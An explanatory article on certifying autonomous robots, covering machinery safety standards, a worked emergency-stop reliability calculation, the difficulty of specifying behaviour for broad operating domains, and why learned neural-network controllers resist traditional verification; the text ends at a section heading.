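# Certifying autonomous robots as their capability and complexity grow

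## What it takes to certify a machine

An autonomous robot decides on at least some of its own movements and carries them out without a person directing each one. Before such a robot works near people, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers developed a routine for this on presses, conveyors, paper cutters and fenced-off robot arms. It ends in a statement that the machine meets a published set of requirements. The routine fits robots less well as they take on more kinds of work, in more places, under more complicated control software. The hardest current case is industrial humanoids, two-legged robots for factory jobs laid out around the human body. Several companies have them in pilot projects. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that no dedicated safety standard for them exists yet.

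### Laws, standards and certificates

A law sets out what a machine must achieve before anyone may sell or use it. The EU's Machinery Directive, for instance, contains essential health and safety requirements in fairly general terms. Standards, each written by a panel of experts, supply the engineering detail, and following them is in principle voluntary. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes standards as guidance on how to prove compliance with the rules, and certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies. It classes this finding as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one.

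ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) uses terms more strictly than everyday speech does. Conformity assessment is the general term for demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. The resulting statement is a declaration if the maker issues it, and a certification only if the issuer is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a certifier is competent and impartial. None of these statements is a legal guarantee by itself.

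Assurance is broader than certification. In safety engineering, it means the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a system, whether or not anyone certifies it. A robot can have either without the other. The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*, a list of unsolved problems in approving robots and autonomous systems, covers two possible failures: some systems may stay out of use because nobody knows how to assess them, and others may go into use without an agreed way to assess them because the rules give no grounds for refusal.

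For a machine sold in Europe, the maker does most of the work. According to a Siemens brochure for machine builders, the maker must assess the risks, design the machine with them in mind, declare conformity and attach the CE mark. Committees write the standards. ISO 13849-1, the most important one for the discussion below, was written by a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) working with its European counterpart. ISO doesn't certify anything and refers anyone who wants a certificate to an outside body. These bodies test and certify many safety-system components. For some products, the law also gives them a role in approving the whole product, but a maker who follows a standard officially listed by the EU can often do without them. National authorities check products on the market and act against those that break the law.

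ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, describes three tiers of machinery standards in its introduction. Type A standards give principles for all machines, and the main one, ISO 12100, explains how to assess and reduce risk. Type B standards apply to many machines, but each covers one aspect of safety, such as safe distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as two-hand controls. ISO 13849-1 is itself a type B standard and covers the reliability of safety-related control systems. Type C standards give detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines, and they take precedence where they differ from type A or B standards.

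A designer who has no type C standard to follow, and so lacks the many difficult judgements already made in one, has to work from the general tiers and decide which safety functions the machine needs. Those tiers are also less general than they appear. ISO notes that most of ISO 13849-1 is based on stationary factory machines, and that the drafters did not consider whether other types, such as mobile machinery, have requirements of their own.

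### From a hazard to a required performance level

The designer starts by defining the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will use it, in what space, for how many years, and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including setting up, cleaning and clearing jams, and estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be. To reduce the risk, designers follow a fixed order. They first try to remove a hazard through the construction of the machine, then put safeguards around what remains, and rely on warnings and instructions last.

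*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through the whole process using a paper-cutting guillotine as an example. An operator slides a stack of paper under the knife by hand, and a hydraulic bar clamps the stack before the knife comes down. The bar can crush a hand, the moving knife can sever one, and the resting knife can cut. The machine's construction protects the operator from the resting knife, because a mechanical link keeps it covered behind the clamping bar. Construction cannot remove the other two hazards, because the bar and knife need a lot of force to clamp and cut the paper.

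So the guillotine needs safety functions. The standard, as quoted by the component maker IDEC, defines a safety function as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. One of the guillotine's keeps the operator's hands outside the danger zone while the knife moves, by requiring both hands on the control.

ISO 13849-1 determines how reliable that function must be through a decision tree with three questions: whether the injury would be reversible, whether a person is exposed often (more than about once every fifteen minutes) or for long, and whether the person could get out of the way. The answers lead to one of five required performance levels, from a to e. For the guillotine, the harm is amputation, the operator reaches in at every cycle, and the knife drops too fast to dodge, so the two-hand control needs level e. The standard lets a designer go down one level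 if the hazardous event is improbable, and guillotines have a good accident record. Hauke and colleagues still keep level e, because the machines with the good record already have level e safety functions, so that record is not evidence that a weaker function would be enough.

ISO concedes that any method of estimating risk gives varying results because its criteria are subjective. From here on, though, the designer has a numerical target, because each performance level (PL) corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure counts as dangerous only if it leaves the safety function unable to act. A fault that stops the guillotine for no reason is a safe failure, even though it costs money. The right-hand column below converts each range into the average running time between dangerous failures.

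| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one per |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

### An emergency stop, worked through

Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, chose a Siemens application example as the benchmark for their humanoid. The example is an emergency stop for a conventional machine, built around a fail-safe version of the company's S7-1500 industrial controller. Like most safety functions, the emergency stop has three parts in a row, which Siemens labels detect, evaluate and react.

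When someone presses the emergency stop button, an input module reads the button over two channels and compares them. The controller commands a stop, and an output module switches off the signal that holds two contactors closed. Contactors are heavy electrically operated switches, and either of these two can cut power to the motors on its own. The machine then coasts or brakes to a standstill. Engineers call this immediate removal of power a Stop Category 0.

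Each of the three subsystems has its own PFHD. Ding and colleagues give two sets of values, one calculated using ISO 13849-1 and the other using IEC 62061, a parallel standard that grades reliability in safety integrity levels (SIL) instead of performance levels.

| Subsystem | What is in it | PFHD by ISO 13849-1 | PFHD by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
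| Evaluation | Input module, controller, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

A dangerous failure in any one subsystem makes the whole chain fail, so the probabilities add up. By the first method, the total is about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running. PL e requires a value below 10⁻⁷, and the emergency stop's total is more than thirteen times lower than that limit. About two thirds of the total comes from the electronics in the middle: 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller and its safe communication, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module.

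Redundancy is the first reason these rates are far lower than a single ordinary switch could achieve. If the contacts of one contactor weld together, the other contactor still opens and cuts power to the motors. ISO 13849-1 sorts such architectures into categories (B, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a separate scale from the stop categories), and both the button and the contactors in the example belong to Category 4, the most demanding. In Category 4, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the system must either detect the fault by the next time the function is needed or keep the function working despite further faults. The category also limits the PL a system can reach, so a single channel without self-tests cannot exceed PL c, however good its parts are.

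Redundancy is lost if nobody notices the first failure. A machine with one welded contactor stops normally until the second one welds too. Diagnostic coverage measures the protection against this. It is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect, weighted by how often each kind of failure occurs. The button and the contactors in the example reach at least 99 percent, the highest of the four grades, because the input module compares the button's two channels and the system monitors whether the contactors actually opened. A contactor that fails to open can typically be caught only when it is commanded to open, so the guidance that Hauke and colleagues cite calls for a test at least once a month at PL e.

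Heat, dirt, a voltage surge or a shared design flaw can make both channels fail together. Engineers estimate this common-cause failure with a factor β, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that would also take out the other channel. Few designers can measure β, so ISO 13849-1 has a checklist of eight countermeasures instead. Separating the two signal paths earns 15 points, using different technologies in them earns 20, and training the designers earns 5. A redundant system needs at least 65 points out of 100, which the drafters treated as equivalent to a β of 2 percent.

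A rough calculation shows how much that small percentage matters. A channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years has a failure rate of 1 divided by 876,000 hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c. If a second, identical channel is added and both are monitored so well that only shared causes still matter, the pair fails about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour with β at 2 percent, which is comfortably PL e. With β at 10 percent, the rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the design drops to PL d. Hauke and colleagues go further, saying that the benefit of redundancy is almost gone at 10 percent or above.

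The calculated rates are approximate and depend on the method. For the same two contactors, the IEC 62061 method, with a deliberately pessimistic β of 10 percent, gives a rate five times higher than the ISO method. For the button, its rate is seven or eight times lower. Both totals still fall within PL e, which is all the classification requires. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine such probabilities exactly, and the standard's simplifications are conservative.

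A more serious gap is that the sum covers only random hardware failures. A misunderstood requirement or a programming mistake is in every copy of the machine from the first day, and no failure rate describes it. Engineers call these systematic failures and try to prevent them with written specifications, reviews by people outside the project, tests at each stage, and documentation. Higher performance levels require stricter methods, and a chain cannot have a higher level than its weakest subsystem, regardless of the sum. PL e therefore means a very low rate of random failures plus a judgement that the developers worked carefully enough.

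### What made the calculation possible

The emergency stop is an easy case, partly because its designers can write the function down completely. Somebody presses the button, the motors lose power within a certain time, and nothing moves again until a person resets the system. The specification template in the handbook by Hauke and colleagues has entries for such details, including the response time, the safe state and what happens in a power cut, and an assessor can check each one. The wording of the function still matters. Hauke and colleagues describe a machine with twenty emergency-stop buttons and fifty drives, the units that power its motors. Counting every drive could push the total over the limit, but a person standing at any one spot is in danger from only a few of them, so the calculation for the worst spot includes one button, the control logic and three drives.

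The parts also have known failure rates, which manufacturers publish. For contactors, the rate is calculated from the number of switching cycles after which a tenth of a batch has failed dangerously. If a manufacturer publishes no rate, designers can use databases or the cautious default values in the standard. All of these figures are averages over many identical parts under ordinary conditions, and the calculation assumes that the rate stays constant over a twenty-year service life.

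The design also seldom changes. Hauke and colleagues treat every modification as a return to an earlier stage of development. If a programmer changes the code, the team must repeat the tests of the module and the integrated system, and then the final validation. If the specification changes, they must also verify it again. This is a bearable nuisance for a machine that changes every few years.

The last condition is that the safe state needs no power, which is easy to overlook because engineers seldom have to think about it. Once the contactors open, the machine stays safe with no controller running and no sensor working. This shortens the calculation. Hauke and colleagues leave motors and hydraulic cylinders out of the safety-related control system if the machine is harmless without energy, since how a motor might fail hardly matters once it has no current. When gravity can still move something,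 as on a vertical axis, the designer has to add a brake or a valve and include its failures in the calculation.

### Autonomy, capability and complexity

People who say that robots are getting harder to certify because they are "more advanced" may mean any of three properties, and a robot can have a lot of one and little of the others.

Autonomy is the extent to which a robot decides and acts without a person directing it or being able to correct it in time. Fisher and colleagues grade it in levels, from machines whose operator is responsible for everything, through systems that an operator must watch and be ready to override, to systems that never need a human. A basic robot vacuum cleaner scores high because it cleans an empty flat with nobody watching, yet it does only one job, has just a few motors and a bumper, and about the worst it can do is trip someone.

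Capability is the range of tasks a robot can do and of conditions in which it can do them. Fisher and colleagues describe a related notion, the scope of autonomy, using the example of a better vacuum cleaner that also plans its cleaning around the owner's day. A remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot is capable but has hardly any autonomy. With its tracks, arm and camera, it can open doors, drag bags and cut wires, in a street or a stairwell, because a trained person makes every decision. The machine can be fairly simple, and an assessor can rely on the operator to deal with much of the messy environment.

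Complexity is the number of parts, states and interactions, in the robot and around it, that an assessor must account for. A welding line in a car factory may have dozens of arms and hundreds of sensors, with many interlocks between them. It has little autonomy or capability, because it repeats the same welds using movements that engineers fixed in advance, but its safety analysis can still be very long. Complexity counts against even small components. Under ISO 13849-1, a simple switch can qualify as a "well-tried" component based on its track record, but a microprocessor generally cannot.

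Designers often trade these properties against one another. Fisher and colleagues observe that a robot with a narrow scope can run with less supervision, and that widening the scope may add tasks it cannot do alone. Developers of industrial humanoids want high levels of all these properties, but pursuing them removes the conditions that made the emergency stop easy to certify. When a robot is supposed to help wherever a factory needs it, its designers have no short list of situations from which to write its safety functions. Control software that has learned from data has no catalogue failure rate, and the failures that matter most may be too rare to count in any practical test. Retraining the software also changes the design. Finally, opening the emergency stop's contactors makes a walking humanoid fall over.

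## Why a wider range of tasks and places is harder to specify

An assessor can check a robot only against requirements that somebody has written down. The requirements for an emergency stop fit on one form. But a robot that moves around homes, hospital wards or busy factory halls runs into situations that its designers never described, so the assessor has no requirements to check it against in those situations. Engineers use the term "operating domain" for the conditions in which they claim a robot is safe, including the place, the people there, the light, the robot's speed and the task. A wider domain makes a robot more useful, but it means more requirements to write.

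### Counting the situations

Suppose four conditions matter for a fenced robot arm: whether the gate is open, whether the arm is in automatic or set-up mode, whether the gripper holds a part, and whether another part is waiting. Each has two possible values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. An engineer could specify the right behaviour for every combination in a morning.

Suppose ten conditions matter for a household robot, such as the floor, the lighting, the clutter, the load in its hands, the people in the room and how they are moving. If each condition has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one for a minute, day and night, would take more than eighteen years. An eleventh condition would multiply that time by five, to nearly 93 years.

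This count overstates the problem, since most combinations don't differ in any way that matters for safety. A robot standing still is about as dangerous on carpet as on tiles. Engineers can group such cases and test one from each group. They can also choose trials so that every pair of values from two different conditions appears in at least one trial. There are only 1,125 such pairs, and each trial covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all. If accidents never depended on more than two conditions at once, those trials could in principle replace the ten million.

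The count also understates the problem because it includes only conditions that somebody thought of. A glass door or a child hiding under a blanket may not be on the list. The order of events can matter too, and the ten million combinations become about 95 trillion for two situations in a row. Accidents can also involve more than two factors. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) write that complex interactions between a system's state and its surroundings are difficult or even impossible to predict, unlike an obvious problem such as bad light for a camera.

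Fisher and colleagues find that much of current certification assumes that the set of possible hazards is finite, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that the set stays the same for the system's whole life. All three assumptions nearly hold for a robot arm working behind a fence, but none of them holds for a robot on a city street.

### The gap between intention and specification

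In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the resulting problem a semantic gap, the difference between what people implicitly want from a system and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They attribute the gap to changing surroundings that nobody can fully describe, a system too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. City traffic is an example of changing surroundings, since it will change as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt to automated ones.

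Transferring a human operator's tasks to software creates work because operators fill gaps in a specification without being asked. Fisher and colleagues point out that pilots are not required to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, but a pilot would notice if one were lost. Software would need an explicit requirement, a way to detect the loss, and instructions to avoid any manoeuvre that depends on the missing wing. They also mention a real case in which an exploding engine set off a series of seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

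Some gaps in a specification come from a lack of agreement rather than a lack of information. Burton and McDermid's term "specification uncertainty" includes the open questions of what counts as acceptably safe behaviour and how much remaining risk people should tolerate. For example, more data about a factory won't settle how close a humanoid carrying a heavy box may pass behind a worker who hasn't seen it.

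With machine learning, engineers can train a system on examples instead of writing a rule for every case. Burton and colleagues argue that this moves the difficulty from writing the specification to showing that the learned behaviour matches the intention. An assessor gets little help with that from a neural network's inner workings.

The more dependable remedy is to narrow the operating domain, although this limits what the system can do. If the household robot's owner fixed five of the ten conditions, 3,125 combinations would remain, or about two days of one-minute trials. Burton and colleagues describe how carmakers restrict some automated driving systems to certain stretches of motorway in good weather with no overtaking, and others to mapped parts of a city.

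*ARC* (2026) takes the idea further and proposes that each authorisation cover one robot, one class of task and one site. *CRAB-H* (2026) adapts this approach to healthcare robots, though its authors declare a commercial interest through Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools. Each narrow authorisation is easier to justify, but twenty robots doing five classes of task at three sites could need up to 300.

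### Hazards with no broken part

An incomplete specification can lead to accidents that the failure rates in the previous section don't cover. For example, low sun through a loading door could wash out a humanoid's camera image, causing the robot to walk into someone it hasn't detected. If the camera, computer and motors all worked as designed, the robot's PFHD could still be excellent.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the design or its specification isn't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 calls its subject the safety of the intended functionality, and its scope includes the limits of sensors and learned components, as well as foreseeable misuse. A situation that exposes such a weakness is called a triggering condition. Engineers search for unknown triggering conditions, change the design or restrict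 the car's use to deal with those they find, and then argue that the remaining ones are sufficiently unlikely.

Burton and McDermid see two weaknesses in this method. ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the remaining unknowns, and in complex systems some will always remain. The standard also concentrates on technical limitations, so they add systemic failures, which come from interactions among a system's parts or with its surroundings. For example, a driver and an automated driving system may each respond sensibly to a different picture of the road, and their decisions may conflict. A worker and a humanoid could conflict in the same way in a narrow aisle.

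### Three layers of decisions

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, try to make the problem manageable by dividing it into three layers according to the kind of decision. They match each layer to how much designers know in advance about the system's surroundings.

The reactions layer handles quick, low-level control, such as an autopilot holding its course. Designers know what surroundings to expect and can model them with continuous mathematics, so they can define an envelope within which the system must stay. The rules layer covers distinct situations that designers have anticipated and for which rules exist, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer covers everything else and contains only general principles and priorities, the software counterpart of what pilots call airmanship.

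In a humanoid factory robot, the reactions layer would keep the robot upright, and the rules layer would make it give way to forklifts. If a fire alarm sounded while an injured person lay across the robot's exit route, there might be no rule that fits, and the principles layer would have to determine the robot's action.

The framework's main novelty is the boundary between rules and principles, which matters because good drivers sometimes break rules, for example by crossing to the wrong side of the road to get around an obstacle. When a system breaks a rule, an assessor has to know why. A car may speed because its software has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues add that German law, when they wrote, did not excuse speeding even to save a life. They want high-level decisions to come from a "rational agent", a program that represents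 its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, so that an assessor can examine its reasons as well as its actions.

### What an assessor can verify at each layer

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Fisher and colleagues compare five methods. Model checking explores every possible execution of a model of the system, and either proves that the requirement always holds or gives a step-by-step counterexample. In theorem proving, an expert constructs a proof and a program checks it. Static analysis searches code for common errors without running it. Runtime verification checks the system's behaviour against a requirement while the system is operating. Testing covers only a sample of runs, so it cannot show that bad behaviour never occurs. The table gives their assessment as of 2020.

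| Method | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Needs coarse models or special numerical techniques | Wide use | Some research, including on ethical choices |
| Theorem proving | Some use, notably at NASA | Wide use | Rare |
| Static analysis | Needs tools for continuous physics | Main area of use | Complex reasoning is an obstacle |
| Runtime verification | Some use | Wide use | Research on monitoring norms and ethics |
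| Testing | Common | Common | No known proposals |

The methods work best for the rules layer, but none of them can supply the requirement. Fisher and colleagues call writing the specification one of the biggest bottlenecks in model checking and the biggest in runtime verification. A model checker's result is only as accurate as the model and requirement that people give it. A static analyser can find a memory error, but it can't detect that a function does something other than what its programmer intended.

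Existing rulebooks are of limited help. The rules of the air are about 15,000 words long, and according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), some passages are ambiguous and formalising the whole text would be impractical. When Matt Webster and colleagues used a model checker to test an unmanned aircraft's control software against the rules, they translated only a subset into logic.

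A proof at the rules layer also depends on perception. If engineers prove that a car stops for every pedestrian it has detected, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian it has missed. Fisher and colleagues consider existing techniques sufficient for the reactions and rules layers of cars, but list how far pedestrian recognition can be trusted as an open question for the principles layer. Burton and colleagues are less reassuring, arguing that engineers already can't fully specify the task of interpreting the scene, which every later decision relies on.

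### What regulators would have to supply

Most standards are written in prose for human readers, and Fisher and colleagues consider it hopeless to translate them automatically into a clean, complete specification with existing tools. One such tool, ARSENAL, turns simple "if" and "when" sentences into formal models but has trouble with the different ways of expressing a negative. Researchers can also infer a model from logs of a system's real behaviour, but that model covers only situations that have already occurred.

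Fisher and colleagues therefore want regulators to state explicitly which rules the system must obey, what its actions should together achieve, and what it must never do. The prohibitions are hard to list because people take them for granted. Their example is that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, should never deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it. In at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave patients doses hundreds of times too high.

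Regulators should also specify a minimum amount of work the system has to do, because otherwise a useless system could meet the safety requirements. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft, and a humanoid robot could avoid hitting anyone by never moving.

One suggestion for finding requirements that nobody has written down is to start from how authorities license people for the same job. Engineers would go through what the licence tests and decide how to test software for it. They would use scenarios rather than a written exam, because software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. They would then list abilities that examiners assume without testing, such as recognising that a strange vibration means trouble. Next, they would identify the relevant laws and the acceptable reasons for breaking them. For example, an unmanned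 aircraft that is about to crash should warn air traffic control and cross a forbidden boundary into an empty area rather than come down among people. Finally, they would look for assumptions about human hands, reaction times and common sense in the equipment that the software will operate.

This procedure suits pilots and drivers better than factory workers. Forklift drivers need training and often a licence, but nobody holds a licence for carrying boxes or sorting parts. For most of a humanoid's jobs, engineers would have to derive the requirements from abilities that employers take for granted, and this step is the least documented part of the procedure.

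### Seven systems compared

Fisher and colleagues apply the framework to seven kinds of system. Their ratings are rough judgements, not measurements, and "scope" is close to capability.

| System | Scope of autonomy | Complexity of decisions | Potential harm | Existing regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Low | Low | None | Low |
| Automated trading system | Low to medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
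| Driverless train | Low to medium | Medium | Very high | High |
| Unmanned aircraft | Medium | High | Very high | Medium |
| Self-driving car | Medium to high | High | High | Low to medium |
| Personal assistant software | High | Very high | Low to medium | Low |
| Home assistant robot | High | Very high | Medium | Low |

The two systems with the broadest scope have little regulation, while the most heavily regulated one runs on rails. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, driverless underground trains in Nuremberg had operated for more than a decade without an accident and with over 99 percent punctuality. Obstacles are rare on underground tracks, but on tram and regional lines, people and animals cross the tracks and storms blow trees onto them. Developers cannot test millions of such situations on a real railway.

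The trading system is an exception because its decisions are simple, yet verification achieves little. Its surroundings are largely other trading systems, whose owners keep their strategies secret. Without a precise model of those systems, nobody can rule out a runaway feedback loop. Verification can therefore fail just because nobody can describe the surroundings, even when the machine is simple.

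The home assistant robot is the closest of the seven to a general-purpose humanoid. It needs all three layers. Regulators have treated such robots as industrial robots, medical devices or ordinary electromechanical equipment. If the robot learns a new behaviour after delivery, somebody has to check that behaviour against the rules, either by taking the robot out of service or by using a method fast enough to work during operation.

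### Work since the framework

Later work has filled in parts of this programme. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), by researchers in Manchester and Maynooth and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out principles for designing and regulating robots in hazardous places. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) analyses all 307 British rules of the road and codes them in the logic programming language Prolog. Some rules needed several statements, and others turned out not to apply to automated cars. A car can consult the coded rules, and an outside party can use them to check its conduct without seeing its source code. This is progress on the rules layer, but it leaves open how the car establishes the facts to which the rules apply.

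In 2024 IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published IEEE 7009, a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, seven years after approving the project (IEEE, 2024). But *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari, Fisher and colleagues, 2024), written for an IEEE working group, still identified basic problems for future research.

Burton and McDermid describe an EU regulation of August 2022 that allows fully automated vehicles to be approved based on a fixed set of scenarios and tests, an assessment of the maker's safety concept, and reporting once the vehicles are in service. The fixed set makes approval possible, but situations outside it have to be addressed through the safety concept and experience on the road.

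### When capability makes certification harder

There is good support for a connection between how capable a robot is and how hard it is to certify, though more capable robots may not always be harder to certify. According to *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, an introductory guide from the UK government's defence laboratory Dstl, autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to unexpected events, but this ability also makes assurance difficult, though not impossible. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), a case study of a software copilot for urban air transport, adds that new ways to fail can appear when machines take over human roles, and that testing scales poorly with complexity.

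McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a milder view in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but need additional methods, mainly where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The two positions are compatible. A designer of humanoids can still identify hazards, reduce risks and verify the result, but each step takes more work and leaves more doubt.

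Burton and McDermid prefer to ask how hard it is to model everything that matters for a given task, which is a better guide to the uncertainty in a robot's specification than the number of tasks it can do. They expect a function that recognises traffic signs and warns the driver about speed limits to leave less uncertainty than one that recognises pedestrians for automated city driving. Signs come in a limited set of designs, while pedestrians vary widely in how they look and move. A robot could therefore learn many more tasks like sign recognition and still be simpler to assure than a robot with a single task like pedestrian recognition.

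Capability may also have no effect on certification. A robot foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that turns images and instructions into plans or movements. A robot arm that runs on one can handle thousands of objects, and nobody can list everything it might do. But if the arm works behind a strong fence, and opening the gate cuts its power before anyone can reach it, it needs the same safety functions as an arm that repeats one weld. The fence has to be designed for the arm's greatest reach, speed and load, which depend on the hardware. The designer would have to revisit the analysis if the new tasks involved knives or hot liquids, or if workers had to come inside to hand over parts.

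Better perception could even make certification easier. Suppose workers regularly enter a robot's cell to straighten parts that an older arm cannot pick up. An arm with better vision can pick up those parts without help, so people enter less often and the safety functions have less risk to control. If the vision fails, the arm misses a part but doesn't injure anyone.

If the designer removes the fence because the new vision system can recognise people, a missed person becomes a dangerous failure, and the designer has to show how rarely it happens across the whole operating domain. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, note that AI can outperform classical approaches in automated driving, and Burton and colleagues cite object recognition with accuracy that can exceed human ability. High average accuracy is evidence that the robot performs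 well, but it does not show that the robot meets a safety requirement.

Dstl's web guide *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems* links the amount of evidence needed to how many systems operate, how long they operate, and how likely and serious a failure would be. A few very capable robots in a short trial may need less assurance than thousands of simpler ones that work for years.

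Capability therefore makes certification harder only if the safety argument depends on the robot behaving correctly in the added tasks and places. A designer can check this by imagining that the control software commands the worst movement the hardware can make. If people would still be safe, the new ability adds nothing to the safety requirements. A humanoid in a fenced cell can pass this check, but one that carries boxes along an aisle where people walk fails it, because their safety depends on where it steps and whether it detects them. Each new aisle, load or group of workers then adds conditions that somebody has to specify.

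## Why learned controllers resist inspection

Even with a complete specification, an assessor has to establish that the robot's software meets it. For hand-written software, engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. A learned controller is control software that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by engineers, so they cannot link each requirement to specific code that implements it.

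### One requirement in hand-written code

Suppose the specification for a humanoid that hands parts to workers requires that its hand never press on a person with more than 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram load. An engineer turns this into a requirement that the software read the force sensor in the wrist a thousand times a second and pull the hand back if the reading exceeds 80 newtons. The margin allows for the arm's reaction time. A programmer writes a few lines that compare the reading with 80 and start the retreat. A tester then feeds in readings of 79, 80 and 81 newtons, a missing signal and a frozen one, and records what the software does.

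An assessor can trace a requirement to specific lines of code and tests. Each line of code should also trace back to a requirement, and a line that doesn't is suspect because it may do something nobody intended.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, relies on this logic. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. The standard is stricter for software whose failure would be worse, with design assurance levels from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also exercise every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the humanoid's tester tried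 only 79 newtons, the retreat code would never run, and the coverage measurement would show that it was untested.

### The same requirement in a neural network

Now suppose a neural network moves the arm. Engineers can't write the force limit into it. They can collect demonstrations in which the arm moves gently, or penalise high forces during training, while an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters. The assessor can trace the requirement to the choice of demonstrations, the training settings and the test results, but not to particular parameters. The network has millions or billions of them, and nobody can identify the ones that hold the force to 100 newtons.

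Code coverage stops being useful too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. By that measure, one picture of an empty table would test the humanoid's network as thoroughly as ten thousand pictures of people.

The requirement may not be expressible in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The inputs are pixel values and words, and the outputs are typically small movements of the hand. No input is labelled "person", and no output is labelled "force", since the force depends on how stiff the arm is and what it hits.

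Engineers can keep the wrist-sensor rule open to inspection by writing it as separate code that overrides the network. They can't do that so easily for a requirement such as "notice when a worker is about to reach into the robot's path", which depends on what the network has learned to recognise. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* advises developers to choose between machine learning and more explicit methods as they would choose a programming language for safety-critical software, with ease of verification as a key factor.

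### From a camera image to a movement

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that use foundation models, describes robot control as a chain of modules. Perception turns the scene into observations, planning turns the observations and an instruction into a plan, and a policy turns the plan into an action. Lower-level software then converts the action into motor commands. In a conventional robot, an engineer can read what passes from one module to the next, such as "person, 0.8 metres away, on the left". A vision-language-action model, a robot foundation model that outputs movements directly, merges several of these steps into one network.

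OpenVLA, for example, is a learned controller with 7 billion parameters. It divides the camera image into patches, then converts each patch and each word of an instruction such as "put the bolt in the tray" into a list of numbers. The network's layers repeatedly combine these lists, so that the numbers for "bolt" depend on the patches where the bolt appears. The model then generates the movement as a series of tokens, much as a chatbot generates words. The tokens stand for small shifts and rotations of the hand and for opening or closing the gripper. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

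The π series of models combines a pretrained vision-language model with a separate "action expert" for continuous control, according to *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Diffusion-based controllers start with random noise and refine it step by step into a trajectory. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple versions often run at only one or two cycles per second on a robot's own computer. At 1.5 cycles per second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 67 centimetres between decisions. OneDP compresses the refinement into a single step and runs at more than 60 cycles per second, which cuts the distance to less than 2 centimetres.

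### What the assessor loses

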